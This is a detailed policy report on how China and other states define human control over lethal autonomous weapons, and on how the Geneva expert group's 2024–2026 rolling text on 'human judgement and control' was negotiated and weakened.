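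China bought Harpy drones from Israel in the 1990s and has since displayed a similar drone of its own, so it has owned weapons that choose their own targets for about thirty years. *Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails*, published by the Canadian think tank CIGI, describes the People's Liberation Army as racing to automate nearly every aspect of its work and finds Beijing's position on autonomous weapons "strategically ambiguous". None of this proves that Chinese officers ignore the rule on human control, since some automation, such as automated supply trucks, would not breach it. But outsiders cannot check whether the weapons that could breach it can be suspended at any time.

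### What the phrase costs Beijing

The ICRC has viewed China's approach more favourably than other outside observers have. In *A humanitarian perspective on military AI*, written for a defence forum in Beijing in 2023, an ICRC adviser called it "encouraging" that China stressed a people-centred approach, which "has connections to" the ICRC's own. The adviser also saw parallels between China's two classes of weapon and the ICRC's proposal to prohibit some autonomous weapons and restrict the rest.

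The ICRC's position differs greatly from China's, though a guest at a host's forum tends to emphasise common ground. The ICRC would ban any autonomous weapon that targets people, and any that is unpredictable, such as one controlled by machine learning. It would therefore ban a drone that hunts foot soldiers, even if the drone had a stop button and never learned anything new. China's list would allow that drone, although both policies are described with the same four Chinese characters.

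Sceptics conclude that Beijing gives up nothing by using the phrase. Mako calls its stance "an undeniably comfortable one with little risk", because the five marks together leave out many of the weapons China is developing. Beijing supports a binding treaty, but only "when conditions are ripe", which means after states agree on definitions, and its own narrow definition helps prevent that agreement. It abstained on the 2025 General Assembly resolution that urged states to finish the Geneva text. Qiao-Franco and Bode (2023), in *Weaponised Artificial Intelligence and Chinese Practices of Human–Machine Interaction*, likewise found that China repeatedly supports a legal ban while promoting a narrow understanding of what it would cover. Mokry (2025), in *The PRC's Expanding Arms Control Agenda*, describes the November white paper as part of a wider effort to present China as a country that shapes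 the rules, in which Beijing is transparent when it suits its interests.

Jin Liang, the Beijing Daily reporter who defended the refusal to sign at A Coruña, inadvertently supported the sceptics by writing that China is catching up quickly in military AI and needs to keep "strategic space" to develop and deploy it. An American official could have given the same candid reason for preferring principles to tests.

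Chinese scholars' defence is mostly about who writes the rules. Zhu, Qiao-Franco and Su (2023), in *致命性自主武器全球治理中“人类控制”的联盟政治*, treat "human control" as a subject of alliance politics, with developed states grouped around the United States on one side and a group of thirteen developing states on the other. If that is right, choosing between "control", "judgement" and "people-centred" is partly choosing which group to side with. Qiao-Franco and van Beek report that Chinese academics complain of "stigmatisation" by the West and advise their government to look for partners in the global South. Such partners may value a formula that promises respect for sovereignty and equal access to technology more than a rule about abort links, which matters mainly to countries that own the munitions.

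This explains reasonably well why the formula is so broad, but not why the part on human control has to be so weak. China could drop the requirement that a weapon have all five characteristics to be banned without weakening its promise not to dominate weaker countries.

Not all Chinese experts seem satisfied with the official wording. Jiang Tianjiao, a scholar at Fudan University, has argued that autonomous lethal weapons conflict with the rule of distinction and with accountable human command, and did not limit the argument to machines that learn or cannot be stopped. Jiang was criticising the Pentagon, but the reasoning applies equally to Chinese weapons. In July 2026 Tsinghua University's security centre (CISS), which has worked with Americans on a glossary of military AI terms, held a seminar that included researchers from the army's Academy of Military Sciences. According to CISS (2026),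 participants discussed how to understand meaningful human control and whether the duty to review new weapons applies to autonomous ones. If people who advise the army have not settled the second question, the promise that weapons are always under human control depends on unsettled procedures.

The latest evidence slightly favours China. Mako expected no change in China's position during 2026, but at the November conference in Geneva, China was among the states that expressed support or willingness for a new protocol, according to the Guardian, as relayed in Bot Mutiny's *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (2026). American delegates also said that Xi and President Trump had discussed the need for human control over autonomous weapons that week. However, a state risks little by expressing willingness when another is certain to object. Russia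 did object, so China never had to say whether it would accept a protocol that banned more than its five marks describe.

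## Where other states stand

Russia, which blocked treaty negotiations in November 2026, describes human control over autonomous weapons as important, as do Austria and Brazil, which wanted the treaty. But Russia, India, Israel and Türkiye treat human control as something each government arranges for its own forces, while Austria, Pakistan, Brazil and many other Latin American, African and Pacific states want a common, legally binding standard. Britain, France, Germany, Japan and South Korea also want common rules, but give more weight to keeping the largest military powers involved.

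Most of these states spoke in September 2026, when the parties to the CCW met to prepare for the November conference. The Geneva expert group had adopted its final report days earlier. The United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties* is a machine-generated transcript of the debate on autonomous weapons. The transcript has only the English interpretation of several speakers' remarks, so small differences in wording mean little.

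### Control in whatever form a government chooses

Russia's delegate said that human control over how a weapon functions helps to ensure compliance with humanitarian law, and that the "specific forms and methods" of that control should be "left up to states". Under this position, each state would decide what counts as control. One government could require an officer to approve every target, while another could accept a signature on the weapon's design.

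Russia considers existing law fully applicable to autonomous weapons and sees no convincing argument for further restrictions. It also thinks these weapons have large advantages that could reduce harm in war. A more accurate munition might hit fewer civilian trucks, which is a reason to measure its accuracy, but Russia did not propose that anyone outside a government should see the measurements.

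Russia's case also rests on national defence. The United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties* (2026), the transcript of the previous day's general debate, records Russia accusing some states and campaigners of using humanitarian concerns, "very often invented ones", to justify bans. Russia is fighting in Ukraine, where AI-assisted weapons have been used, according to a Reuters report carried by ThePrint. Both armies jam each other's drones, so a rule requiring a working link to an operator would deprive them of weapons that still work when jammed. This may help explain Russia's position, though Russia did not give it as a reason.

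Russia's choice of forum also limits what states can discuss. In its 2025 submission to the UN on military AI as a whole, Russia called the Geneva expert group the "optimal forum", but the group cannot take up software such as Maven unless the parties widen its mandate. Russia's preference for this group is consistent with its votes against the General Assembly's resolutions on military AI.

In September Russia promised to work constructively towards a new mandate for the group, but said that the group should remain a forum for discussions. It was therefore less of a reversal than it seems when, according to Løvold, the head of Russia's delegation reportedly said in November that Moscow had sent no instructions to accept "negotiations" of any kind.

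India has been much more specific about what control requires. The draft text before the expert group in September 2025 called for "context-appropriate human judgement and control". India told that session that the term "does not imply continuous human involvement during system operation", and that earlier decisions on design, programming and mission planning should be able to satisfy it (India 2025). On this reading, the commander in the truck example could set the search area and launch the munitions without supervising them afterwards.

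India's objection was partly about drafting. States had accepted "human judgement" in 2019 and "control" in 2023 but, India noted, had never linked the two. It worried that joining them might create duties in design, deployment or use that states would interpret differently. It also asked which factors make up the "context", suggesting the complexity of the environment, the type of mission, the target and the weapon's capabilities. The question was fair, because an officer cannot apply a context-dependent rule without knowing which parts of the context count. India did not reject the term and offered to keep discussing it.

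India sounded stricter in June 2026 than it had in September 2025. At the UN's informal exchanges on military AI that June, NDTV reports, Ambassador Charanjeet Singh said that human judgement and oversight must continue "throughout the AI lifecycle". A weapon's life cycle includes its use, so a listener could easily have concluded that India wanted someone to supervise each attack. His statement is compatible with the September one if oversight during use only means monitoring how the system performs. The difference may be because governments tend to be more careful when their words may bind them. In September India was discussing wording that might enter a binding instrument, while the June meeting could produce only a summary.

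India says that states live in "differing security realities" and that rules should not stigmatise new technology or impede research. Singh also asked for fair access to AI for developing countries. In the general debate India defended the needs of states "with long borders", but it was talking about landmines. In May 2025 Pakistan's army said it had shot down dozens of Israeli-made Harops, camera-carrying loitering munitions related to the Harpy, that India had launched. A government that uses such weapons has a practical reason to want a rule that mission planning can satisfy, so the fighting may also have influenced India's position, though this is an inference.

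Türkiye stated its interpretation on 4 September 2026, hours before the expert group adopted its report. According to the United Nations transcript, its delegate said that references to control and human judgement "do not establish new legal standards" and do not require "constant direct human control" in every phase of a weapon's use. The delegate said a weapon may act autonomously within limits that a person has authorised, and gave navigation and self-protection as examples.

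Türkiye has never joined the 1977 protocol that requires states to review new weapons. Its delegate said that "must" in the report refers only to duties each state already has, and that each state should conduct legal reviews according to its own obligations. Türkiye also refused to treat the report's rules as customary law, which binds states whether or not they have joined a treaty, and said the report should not be read as requiring a state to share source code or training data.

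The delegate mentioned the freedom to pursue "research, development and industrial activities". Türkiye is a major exporter of armed drones, so commercial interest probably plays a part, though the delegate did not mention exports. India and Israel have also not joined the 1977 protocol and may share the legal concern. That concern cannot be the whole explanation, because Pakistan has not ratified the protocol either, yet it wants a treaty.

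Israel said the least about people. In its two statements that September, it praised the expert group's report, stressed that it does not prejudge the nature of any future instrument, and did not explain what control requires. It said it was concerned about "rogue states" and the terrorist groups that act as their proxies, which it accused of abusing the law of war. Israel makes the Harpy and the Harop, and its air defences often have only seconds to stop a rocket, so a duty to consider every engagement individually would affect both its exports and its defences. The link between these interests and Israel's position is also an inference.

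These four states reject constant control, but that does not itself separate them from their critics, since even Article 36's standard would probably let a Harpy search a small enough area. They disagree mainly about who decides whether the area is small enough. There is a case for leaving this to governments, because they know their weapons and will not publish error rates that an enemy could exploit. But if each government decides for itself what counts as control, every government will meet the requirement.

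### A common standard that a government could break

Austria made that objection in September without naming Russia. It wanted to avoid "a myriad of national approaches and interpretations", which could undermine international law. It says humans "must always remain in control", and it wants a protocol that separates acceptable weapons from unacceptable ones. It calls this a legal, ethical and moral imperative. "Always" sounds much stricter than the Turkish reading, but Austria did not say whether someone must watch the weapon throughout or whether limits set beforehand are enough. Austria is militarily neutral and has small armed forces, so a strict rule would probably put it at little disadvantage.

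Belgium is a NATO member that wants a binding protocol. According to the United Nations transcript of the expert group's March 2026 session, Belgium argued that military commanders need a clear framework "because they will be held accountable if something goes wrong". Belgian developers and arms manufacturers also wanted guidance, to reduce their legal risks. This is one of the better arguments for a common standard, since it is based on what officers need. For example, a commander who searches 100 square kilometres and destroys a civilian truck cannot know in advance whether a court will think the area was too large.

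Pakistan places duties on both engineers and soldiers. It argued in 2025 that compliance must begin in development, and in September that year it joined the call to start negotiations. In March 2026 it asked the group to preserve the draft text, preferably as an annex to the report. Its delegate recalled that negotiators working past midnight at the 2023 session had deleted almost everything. According to Løvold, Pakistan said at the November 2026 conference that the decision on autonomous weapons "makes or breaks the credibility of this convention".

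Pakistan has nuclear weapons and a large army, so the demand for binding rules does not come only from states with nothing to regulate. Its rivalry with India may explain part of its position. India has the larger defence budget, and a rule that bound both countries could limit an arms race that Pakistan would find hard to win. That is again an inference, but Pakistan's conduct in the Conference on Disarmament, another Geneva body that works by consensus, supports it. Pakistan has for years blocked talks there on a treaty to end the production of material for nuclear bombs, arguing that it would lock in India's advantage.

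#### Latin America

Brazil considers control and human judgement central to complying with the law, and wants a new CCW protocol that spells out how to exercise them. It regretted that the expert group's report dropped references to reliable, predictable and traceable weapons. Its main argument for acting is urgency, since regulation "cannot be indefinitely postponed". Brazil, Ireland and Norway coordinated the joint statement that 47 states made in September in favour of negotiations.

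Mexico wants a person to judge whether an attack would be lawful and to control the weapon's operation and effects, both for accountability and to comply with the law. It also says more than most states about checking weapons. In the United Nations' *6th Meeting* (2026), the transcript of an expert group session on 2 September, Mexico supported legal reviews in advance and asked for tests that reflect the unpredictability of real combat. For the truck-hunting software, that would mean testing on mud tracks as well as tarmac.

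Panama complained that the report lacked guidance on how to apply human judgement and control in practice. Panama wanted to cut the expert group's meetings to five days at most if the group could not negotiate. Panama has no army, and neither does Costa Rica, which joined the call for negotiations in 2025. A rule on operators would not restrict them, but states without armies also have more reason than most to rely on law for their protection.

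Cuba's demands are the widest. It wants a treaty that bans lethal autonomous weapons and regulates semi-autonomous ones, and the regulation might also cover software like Maven. It asks for meaningful human judgement and control throughout a weapon's life cycle. Yet in the general debate Cuba refused to move from the CCW's original protocol on landmines to the stricter amended version, citing the defence of its territory. Cuba presumably sees more use for mines than for autonomous weapons, in which case its support for a rule depends partly on how useful it finds the weapon being restricted.

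#### Africa, the Pacific and Asia

African states act largely as a group. According to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026), the African parties to the CCW backed a legally binding instrument in March 2026. In September they called the draft from the start of the final session "a sufficient foundation for negotiations". South Africa, which expects operators to engage directly with a weapon during targeting, wanted a clear mandate to negotiate but warned against moving the talks out of the CCW, which it thought would deepen divisions between states. Reuters counts Sudan among the wars where AI-assisted weapons have appeared. Many African governments may expect to buy or face such weapons rather than build them, which would give them an interest in rules for manufacturers, though African states did not give this reason in their September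 statements.

In the Pacific, New Zealand wants a binding instrument with "common obligations and standards", arguing that autonomous weapons make it harder to uphold humanitarian law. Article 36 lists Nauru, Kiribati and Samoa among the supporters of the September 2025 call, the last two as observers. None of the three has an army, so for them a standard on human control would almost entirely restrict other states' forces.

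Some Asian governments want rules just as strict. Sri Lanka would ban weapons that operate outside human control or directly target people. It also proposed yearly reviews of progress under the convention until 2031, with ways of monitoring new military uses of AI. No other government came closer to proposing outside checks in the September debates, although Sri Lanka's proposal did not include weapons inspections. The Philippines argued that autonomous weapons concern everyone, not mainly the great military powers.

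The State of Palestine's delegate explicitly linked its policy to war. The delegate said that companies and armies develop and test new targeting systems mostly on people in the global South, including Palestinians, and then sell them as "battle-tested". Palestine wants all weapons to remain under "meaningful human control" and would ban any autonomous system designed or used to target people. Its approach is mainly about the people being targeted.

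The evidence is mixed on whether safe countries are more likely than threatened ones to want strict rules. Norway and Finland both border Russia and both joined the 2025 call to negotiate, and Norway helped to coordinate the later one. Poland and the three Baltic states, which also border Russia, are not on Article 36's list. A dangerous neighbour may make a government cautious about limits on its own weapons, or make it want limits on the neighbour's.

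### Common rules that the major powers would accept

Singapore made the clearest case for delaying a binding treaty. It told the September meeting that many would consider such a treaty the gold standard, but that a premature one would fall short of that. It said a treaty would "hardly be considered effective" if the states most able to build and use autonomous weapons stayed out. Britain, France, Germany, Japan and South Korea share much of this view, though some are closer to Austria's position than others.

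France is among the closest. It supports prohibiting some systems and regulating others, and welcomed the report's statement that humans exercise control over autonomous weapons. It also named the questions that experts still had to settle, including legal reviews of modified weapons, testing, accountability, and limits on a weapon's ability to change the parameters of its own mission. Without such limits, the munitions in the truck example could enlarge their box from 4 square kilometres to 100 if they found nothing, and the commander's original limit would no longer protect people outside it. France joined the 2025 call for negotiations. In 2026 it said the next mandate could be to negotiate an instrument, but it was ready to accept any mandate that could win consensus.

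Germany also joined the 2025 call, and in September 2026 wanted work to continue on "a meaningful instrument". It expects people to exercise control mostly before the weapon selects and engages a target. It considered the expert group's report an excellent result given how far apart states had been. France and Germany are both rearming because of Russia and expect to fight any war alongside American forces. Accepting limits that the United States rejects would be awkward for them, which may explain why neither made a binding treaty a condition, though neither government gave this reason.

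Britain's position changes more from one forum to another. In September 2024 the prime minister, Keir Starmer, told the UN General Assembly that militaries were using AI "without agreed rules" and promised that Britain would "lead again". In May 2025 Britain helped lead a joint statement in New York that called the CCW the "best opportunity" for progress on autonomous weapons. Four months later, it did not join the 42 states that said in the CCW that they were ready to negotiate. Article 36, a British group that campaigns for a treaty, believes the New York statement was meant to keep the subject out of the General Assembly.

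British diplomats would probably describe this differently. In September 2026 they said that the next mandate should command broad support and preserve the consensus that states had just reached. A call that the United States and Russia opposed could have put that consensus at risk. But Starmer's complaint was about missing rules, and Britain has put more effort into defending the forum than into proposing what the rules should be. It defines judgement and control quite clearly but does not specify how much of either an army needs.

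Japan wants norms that are "universal and effective", and rules that can "command consensus". It stressed that the CCW's 128 parties include the major players, and that discussions should balance humanitarian and security considerations. South Korea likewise wants every major state involved so that the work stays "practical, effective, and unified". Neither country said in its September statements what an operator must do, although South Korea had earlier been willing to accept "human control" if a short note explained it. Japan's neighbours include China, Russia and North Korea, and South Korea shares a heavily mined border with the North. Either could reasonably fear a treaty that bound its own forces but not its neighbours', though this too is an inference.

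South Korea warned in September that dividing work on autonomous weapons between forums would weaken that work. This is consistent with its sponsorship of the General Assembly's resolutions on military AI as long as the Assembly deals only with systems other than autonomous weapons. India is in a similar position, since it co-sponsored the June exchanges and used them to warn of competing sets of rules.

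The November conference was a test of waiting for every state to agree. The New Indian Express' *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026) reported that most countries favoured a binding agreement but that those with the technology, including the United States and Russia, were reluctant. According to Jurist, Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama lead the push for a protocol. Supporters of a treaty weakened their proposal several times overnight, and Russia still rejected the word "negotiate". If negotiations cannot begin without Russia's agreement, it decides what the others may discuss. A treaty made elsewhere would be worth much more if Britain, France, Germany, Japan and South Korea joined it, since all five have advanced armed forces and arms industries. So far they have preferred to stay in the CCW.

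### The positions compared

The table compares these positions with those of the United States and China. A dash means that the state's statements described here leave the question open.

| State | Which humans | What they must do | When | Who checks | Rules wanted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Commanders, operators | Use "appropriate" judgement | Varies by weapon | Pentagon, military courts | Voluntary norms |
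| China | Designers, commanders | Keep control, able to suspend | "At any time" | Each state | Treaty "when conditions are ripe" |
| Russia | — | Control how the weapon functions | — | Each state | No new limits |
| India | Designers, programmers, planners | Make the main decisions | Before use can suffice | Each state, sharing practice | More discussion first |
| Israel | — | — | — | — | More discussion |
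| Türkiye | Whoever authorises the mission | Set its limits | Before use can suffice | Each state | Non-binding framework |
| Austria | — | "Always remain in control" | Always | — | Binding protocol |
| Pakistan | Developers, soldiers | Prevent bias, use lawfully | From development on | — | Binding rules |
| Brazil | — | Exercise control and judgement | During use | — | Binding protocol |
| Mexico | Weapon's user | Judge the attack, control its effects | Before and during use | Legal reviewers, testers | Binding rules |
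| South Africa | Senior officers, operators | Authorise, then engage directly | Authorisation and targeting | — | Negotiated instrument |
| United Kingdom | — | Decide on the attack, govern its effects | — | — | Mandate with broad support |
| France | — | Exercise control | — | Reviewers of modified weapons | Instrument, form open |
| Germany | — | Exercise control | Mostly before target selection | — | "Meaningful instrument" |
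| Japan | — | — | — | — | Rules by consensus |
| South Korea | — | "Human control", if explained | — | — | Rules with all major states |

States that agree about negotiating a treaty do not necessarily agree about human control. Germany and South Africa both want negotiations, but Germany accepts that people may exercise most of their control before the weapon selects a target, while South Africa's idea of control involves an operator during targeting. If they negotiated a treaty, they would still have to settle whether the commander who launched the truck-hunting munitions had to keep supervising them. India, like Germany, accepts that most control may come before target selection, but in 2025 Germany was ready to negotiate common rules and India was not.

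The states are closer on who should check compliance. None of the sixteen asked in the September debates for an international inspector with access to weapons, logs or legal reviews. Even Mexico, which wants demanding tests, did not propose showing the results to other governments. A binding protocol would still make some difference, because other states could accuse a government of breaking a rule it had accepted, but to prove the accusation they would need records that only that government's army holds.

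## How the Geneva text on human control was written and weakened

From 2024 to 2026, the Geneva expert group tried to set out what human control of an autonomous weapon involves, in words every government could accept. Its chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, introduced a draft at the second session of 2024 and kept revising it, so diplomats called it the rolling text. Over the three years, the group held 30 days of formal meetings and many informal ones. Because any party could have blocked the final version, the text is better evidence of what states will agree to than their speeches are, though it is not binding.

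### The December 2025 text

The GGE on LAWS text of 18 December 2025 covers the human role mainly in two clauses. Under the first, states need "context-appropriate human judgement and control" to keep the use and effects of autonomous weapons within international law. The second lists the measures by which they "should" achieve this:

1. A responsible chain of command operates the weapon, and a human assesses the legal obligations, with due regard for ethical considerations.
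2. The people responsible for using the weapon can adequately anticipate and control its effects, including by limiting the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of engagements.
3. The weapon cannot significantly change its own mission parameters without human intervention, for example by learning during the mission.
4. Someone can deactivate the weapon in time, "and/or" it can destroy, deactivate or neutralise itself.
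5. The weapon operates within a defined perimeter and attacks only military objects.

A commander using munitions that hunt for trucks could work from this list. The fourth measure is weaker than it appears, because "and/or" allows a self-destruct timer to take the place of a person who can switch the munitions off. A timer limits how long the munitions search, but it won't end the search early if a school bus turns onto the road.

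The draft leaves each state to check its own compliance. Governments must have "effective internal mechanisms" for investigating incidents that may have broken the law, but sharing experience of legal reviews is voluntary.

The version of 8 November 2024, which Digital Watch summarises, prohibited autonomous weapons that operate without context-appropriate human control and judgement. A year later, the text no longer banned weapons for lacking such control. Human Rights Watch's *Statement to CCW GGE Consultation on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2026) asked for an explicit prohibition and said the substance mattered more than the exact term.

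The December draft did prohibit using a weapon if its effects "cannot be anticipated and limited" as humanitarian law requires. An army that ignored the five measures might break that rule, but proving it would require showing that the army could not control the weapon's effects. Under the 2024 wording, the lack of control would itself have been a violation.

### From June to the night of 4 September

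In den Bosch circulated a new version on 5 June 2026 and included it in the group's draft final report on 7 July. On 11 August he circulated "additional suggestions", which were meant to start discussion and did not replace the draft. The last session opened on 31 August, and delegations received a revised report on the morning of 3 September.

Delegations were still negotiating on Friday afternoon. According to the United Nations transcript, the chair proposed to "stop the clock", a diplomatic device for running past a deadline, and to reconvene in another room at half past seven. That explains why he dates the adoption to 4 September, while Human Rights Watch says the meeting ended in the early hours of 5 September.

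The table compares three stages of the text. Its September column combines the chair's revised draft of 3 September with reports from the chair, Türkiye and Human Rights Watch about the version that states adopted.

| Clause | December 2025 | June 2026 | September 2026 | Who wanted the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Central phrase | "Context-appropriate human judgement and control" | "Human judgment and control", not necessarily constant or direct | "Control and human judgment" | United Kingdom, Israel, Australia, Japan |
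| Law that control must uphold | International law, "in particular" humanitarian law | Same | Probably international law applicable in armed conflict | United States; Israel wanted humanitarian law only |
| Ban on use if effects cannot be anticipated and limited | In | In | Kept | — |
| Limits on targets, duration and area | In | In | Kept on 3 September, close to the 2023 wording | China wanted only target types |
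| Limit on number of engagements | In | In | Apparently dropped | Denmark welcomed the deletion |
| Separate limit to a perimeter and military objects | In | No longer separate | Not restored | — |
| No self-modified mission parameters | In | In | Kept, for "material" changes | United States, Israel and China objected |
| Deactivation | In | In | Not among the reported deletions | United States and China wanted it qualified |
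| Ethical considerations | In | In | Cut | Israel, China |
| Ban on making or transferring unlawful systems | In | In | Cut | States that rejected "shall" |
| Design and development | In | In | Cut | — |
| Predictable, reliable, traceable, explainable | Out | Back in | Cut | — |

The final text was weaker than the June draft in most places where it changed. According to a United Nations transcript, Austria complained at a meeting the following week that a few delegations had brought "partly fundamental changes" at the last minute. Human Rights Watch names Russia and the United States among the states that insisted on weakening widely supported provisions, but it does not attribute each deletion to a particular government.

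The chair removed the paragraph banning the making and transfer of unlawful weapons, although no one opposed its aim. Some delegations refused the word "shall" because it sounded like a treaty, while the chair feared that "should" would weaken duties that states already had, as he explained in the United Nations transcript of 3 September. He left the paragraph for possible treaty negotiations. Austria, Brazil and Belgium said they regretted its removal.

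### Does the control have to be human?

In August the chair proposed reversing the phrase "human judgement and control" to read "control and human judgement", and states spent much of Tuesday 1 September arguing about the change. Most readers take "human" to cover both nouns in the first version, but it covers only "judgement" in the second, so the control might come from a machine.

Israel supported the change. According to the United Nations transcript, its delegate said that the older phrase invited people to read it as "ongoing human control over the operation of the system". Israel wanted judgement to include decisions on design and mission planning. The United Kingdom argued more generally that human mechanisms are only one part of the controls an armed force may need, and that human judgement in applying the law is what matters.

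This argument has some merit, because a geographical boundary or a timer in a munition's software controls the munition and can stop an attack without anyone acting at that moment. Pakistan replied that people set the boundary and the timer, so the control is still theirs. It warned that dropping "human" from the text would suggest that control is something "systems might apply", or even that a machine could control itself.

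Finland unintentionally showed that this reading was plausible. While objecting to a different proposal, its delegate said that an autonomous weapon's "onboard intelligence and self-control" could abort an attack after a human operator no longer could. Such a feature could save lives, for example if a munition hunting for trucks detects a red cross on a roof and turns away. But an army could then describe a munition as under control because it checks itself, and the phrase would no longer specify what the commander had to do.

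Some delegations already saw the older phrase as a compromise. Belgium recalled that it and many others had first asked for "meaningful human control". Norway called "human judgment and control" a major concession. Sri Lanka worried that courts would find it harder to hold a commander responsible if control became a technical matter, because criminal liability depends on what a person knew and intended.

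The order of the terms also implied a view of how judgement and control relate. African states had argued that judgement comes first and guides control. Pakistan cited this argument in favour of the old order, while Japan agreed with it but still supported the new one.

The chair's next sentence made the reversal tolerable by specifying that "human beings exercise such control directly or indirectly". Greece preferred the original order but accepted the new one because this sentence made clear who exercises control. Canada and Bulgaria also made their agreement conditional on keeping the sentence. Human Rights Watch (2026) still wanted "human" attached to both nouns.

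The reversed order seems to have stayed in the adopted report. Türkiye referred to "control and human judgment" throughout the text on the last afternoon, and the chair used the same order when he presented the report. He also said that the report specifies how states exercise both. If it still specifies that people exercise the control, the reversal did limited damage, but officials may quote the short phrase without the sentence that explains it.

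### Judging once or judging again

In the second sentence of the chair's August version, people exercise control directly or indirectly, "provided they determine", based on the attack's anticipated effects, that the use will comply with humanitarian law. Norway read this as suggesting that one decision before launch is enough.

Suppose a commander decides at dawn that few civilians use a road and sends munitions to search it for eight hours. At noon, families fleeing a nearby town start driving along it. The dawn decision was honest and perhaps correct, and the commander has done what the August sentence requires, whether or not anyone can still call the munitions back. For this reason, Pakistan objected that such a determination could become a substitute for control.

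Ireland proposed a stricter version, in which people must also remain able to act on their judgement "throughout the operation of the system". Norway suggested adding that this includes cases where changing circumstances require a new assessment. It argued that the 1977 protocol requires constant care to spare civilians, so this care must continue after launch.

Singapore thought Ireland's wording was impossible to apply to air defence, where missiles arrive within seconds and nobody could usefully intervene. Finland pointed out that every weapon has a point of no return; an artillery crew, for example, cannot recall a shell it has fired.

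These were good objections to the word "throughout", but not to the idea behind it. Norway answered that the proposal did not demand constant supervision. It meant that, whenever the law requires a judgement, somebody must be able to apply the result to the weapon. The law may require no second judgement for a missile interceptor that flies for ten seconds, but it almost certainly does for munitions that search a road for eight hours. Finland suggested deleting "throughout the operation of the system", which would have kept the duty to be able to act on a judgement without suggesting that an operator must supervise the weapon constantly.

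Israel, by contrast, wanted to remove the human determination. It argued that humanitarian law does not require one for each use, and that the text should specify the legal result instead of the decision-making process. But a text that requires only a lawful result adds nothing to existing law. Belgium and Ireland both said they did not want these paragraphs to merely restate that law.

The United States moved closer to the majority on this point between March and September. In March it rejected the term "human control" and offered "good faith human judgement and care" instead. By September, according to Pakistan's summary of an American proposal, it accepted that people should give effect to their judgements through direct or indirect control, including measures taken before use. Pakistan welcomed this but distinguished care, a standard of conduct, from capacity, an ability to act.

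### A list of duties or a list of options

States also disagreed about whether an army has to take all the measures. Egypt, Belgium, Colombia and the Red Cross wanted them to be requirements. Australia said it could not support wording that made them necessary in all circumstances, and Canada and Finland also saw them as options. Israel proposed saying that measures "can include, where appropriate" the items on the list, a standard that every army would meet.

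The Red Cross delegate argued that the measures were already as flexible as they could be. They set no maximum area or flight time, and some require only that a user *can* limit the effects, not that the user does so. Making such measures optional as well would leave them with almost no content.

The United States agreed that "can" was too weak, because people comply with the law by limiting harm, not by being able to limit it. It named three things it considered always necessary: a responsible human chain of command, an assessment of the expected effects, including civilian casualties, and measures that limit civilian harm. In one respect this was stricter than the chair's draft. For example, a commander who could shrink a search box but left it at 100 square kilometres would meet a rule about what users "can" do, but might not meet the American one.

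The American delegates were more cautious about stopping a weapon after launch. They wanted armies to deactivate it "to the extent feasible" when it no longer served its military purpose, wording they took from the convention's rules on landmines. A munition still searching for military trucks would be serving its purpose even if families had begun using the road. The United States proposed a separate measure for that situation, again where feasible, to redirect, suspend or cancel an engagement. The feasibility condition matters in both cases because the army chooses whether its weapons have a radio link, and it will never be able to recall munitions it bought without one.

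China's requests were harder to reconcile with its public position. It supported restoring the original phrase, "human judgment and control", and said human control should be a core element. But it then asked the group to delete the limits on scale, duration and area, which it called "quite limiting", and keep only the limit on types of target. In its 2022 paper, China said that for a weapon to be acceptable, people must be able to suspend it "at any time", but in September 2026 it proposed that developers incorporate deactivation and self-destruction "as needed".

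So the phrase a government preferred did not reliably show how much it would restrict its own forces. China defended the word "human" but tried to remove the limits on time and space, which protect the most people in the truck example. The United States disliked the phrase "human control" but would have made some limits on civilian harm compulsory.

#### How many strikes, and who may change the mission

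The chair dropped the limit on the number of engagements from the August suggestions, on the grounds that "scale of operation" already covered it. Portugal, Ireland, Egypt, Nigeria, Norway and the Red Cross wanted it restored. Norway described it as a practical way to require new authorisation after a certain number of strikes. On 3 September the chair said the measure was now essentially in line with the group's 2023 report, which had no such limit. Removing the limit weakened the text, because a cap on strikes is the best protection when software makes far more mistakes in the field than in testing.

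The rule against weapons changing their own missions fared better. The August version barred substantial changes to a weapon's mission parameters unless "a human" made or authorised them. Belgium pointed out that this could be any human, including an employee of the manufacturer, and wanted it to be someone operating the system. Israel would have allowed any modification that did not lead to a violation of humanitarian law, since a lawful update might take place within limits set in advance. China feared that the rule implied constant supervision.

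Some version of the rule was still in the text on the last afternoon. Türkiye was still putting its interpretation of that paragraph on record, which would have been pointless if the paragraph had been removed.

### Which weapons the text covers

A rule on human control also depends on which weapons count as autonomous. The December text described them in the usual way, as weapons that can find and attack targets without an operator's intervention. The group argued over two exceptions.

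One proposal would have counted only weapons *designed* to work this way. Ireland called that a loophole, and the proposal was left out of the text. Just before adoption, the chair said, according to the United Nations transcript, that the test is what a system "is capable of doing", whatever its purpose or main function. This test is broader than the one in the Pentagon's directive. A munition with an autonomous mode that doctrine forbids using would escape the Pentagon's senior review but fall within the Geneva description.

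The other exception was for weapons that attack a "specific group of targets" chosen by people. Bangladesh preferred "group of specific targets", to make sure that a person had picked each target. The chair settled on an understanding very like the Pentagon's. Under it, personnel must have identified the particular group themselves, so the Harpy counts as autonomous.

Brazil and Ireland also worried that a person's identification of a target becomes less reliable the longer a weapon takes to find it. A person may correctly identify a convoy at dawn, but by the afternoon the soldiers may have surrendered or civilian drivers may have joined the column. The chair's recorded understanding does not mention elapsed time, so the exception could still cover an attack made hours after the identification.

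### Predictability and explainability

In an earlier version of the text, states were asked to ensure that a weapon's effects were "adequately predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable" to the people responsible for using it. The December draft left this out, and Human Rights Watch called for its return in January 2026. The June draft restored the four ideas, and the chair tried to keep them by offering an explanation on 3 September, but the report that states adopted did not include them.

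Each of the four words sets a different requirement. The truck-hunting munitions would be predictable if the commander could say roughly what they would strike on this road, and reliable if they consistently struck it. They would be traceable if an investigator could reconstruct how they came to hit a particular vehicle, and explainable if someone could also say why the software classified it as military.

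ICRC (2026) argued that this clause works with the ban on effects that users cannot anticipate to put into practice the existing prohibition on indiscriminate weapons and attacks. It is hard to see how a commander could anticipate the effects of an unpredictable weapon. At the reading of the revised draft, one delegation called reliability, predictability and traceability "prerequisites", according to a United Nations transcript.

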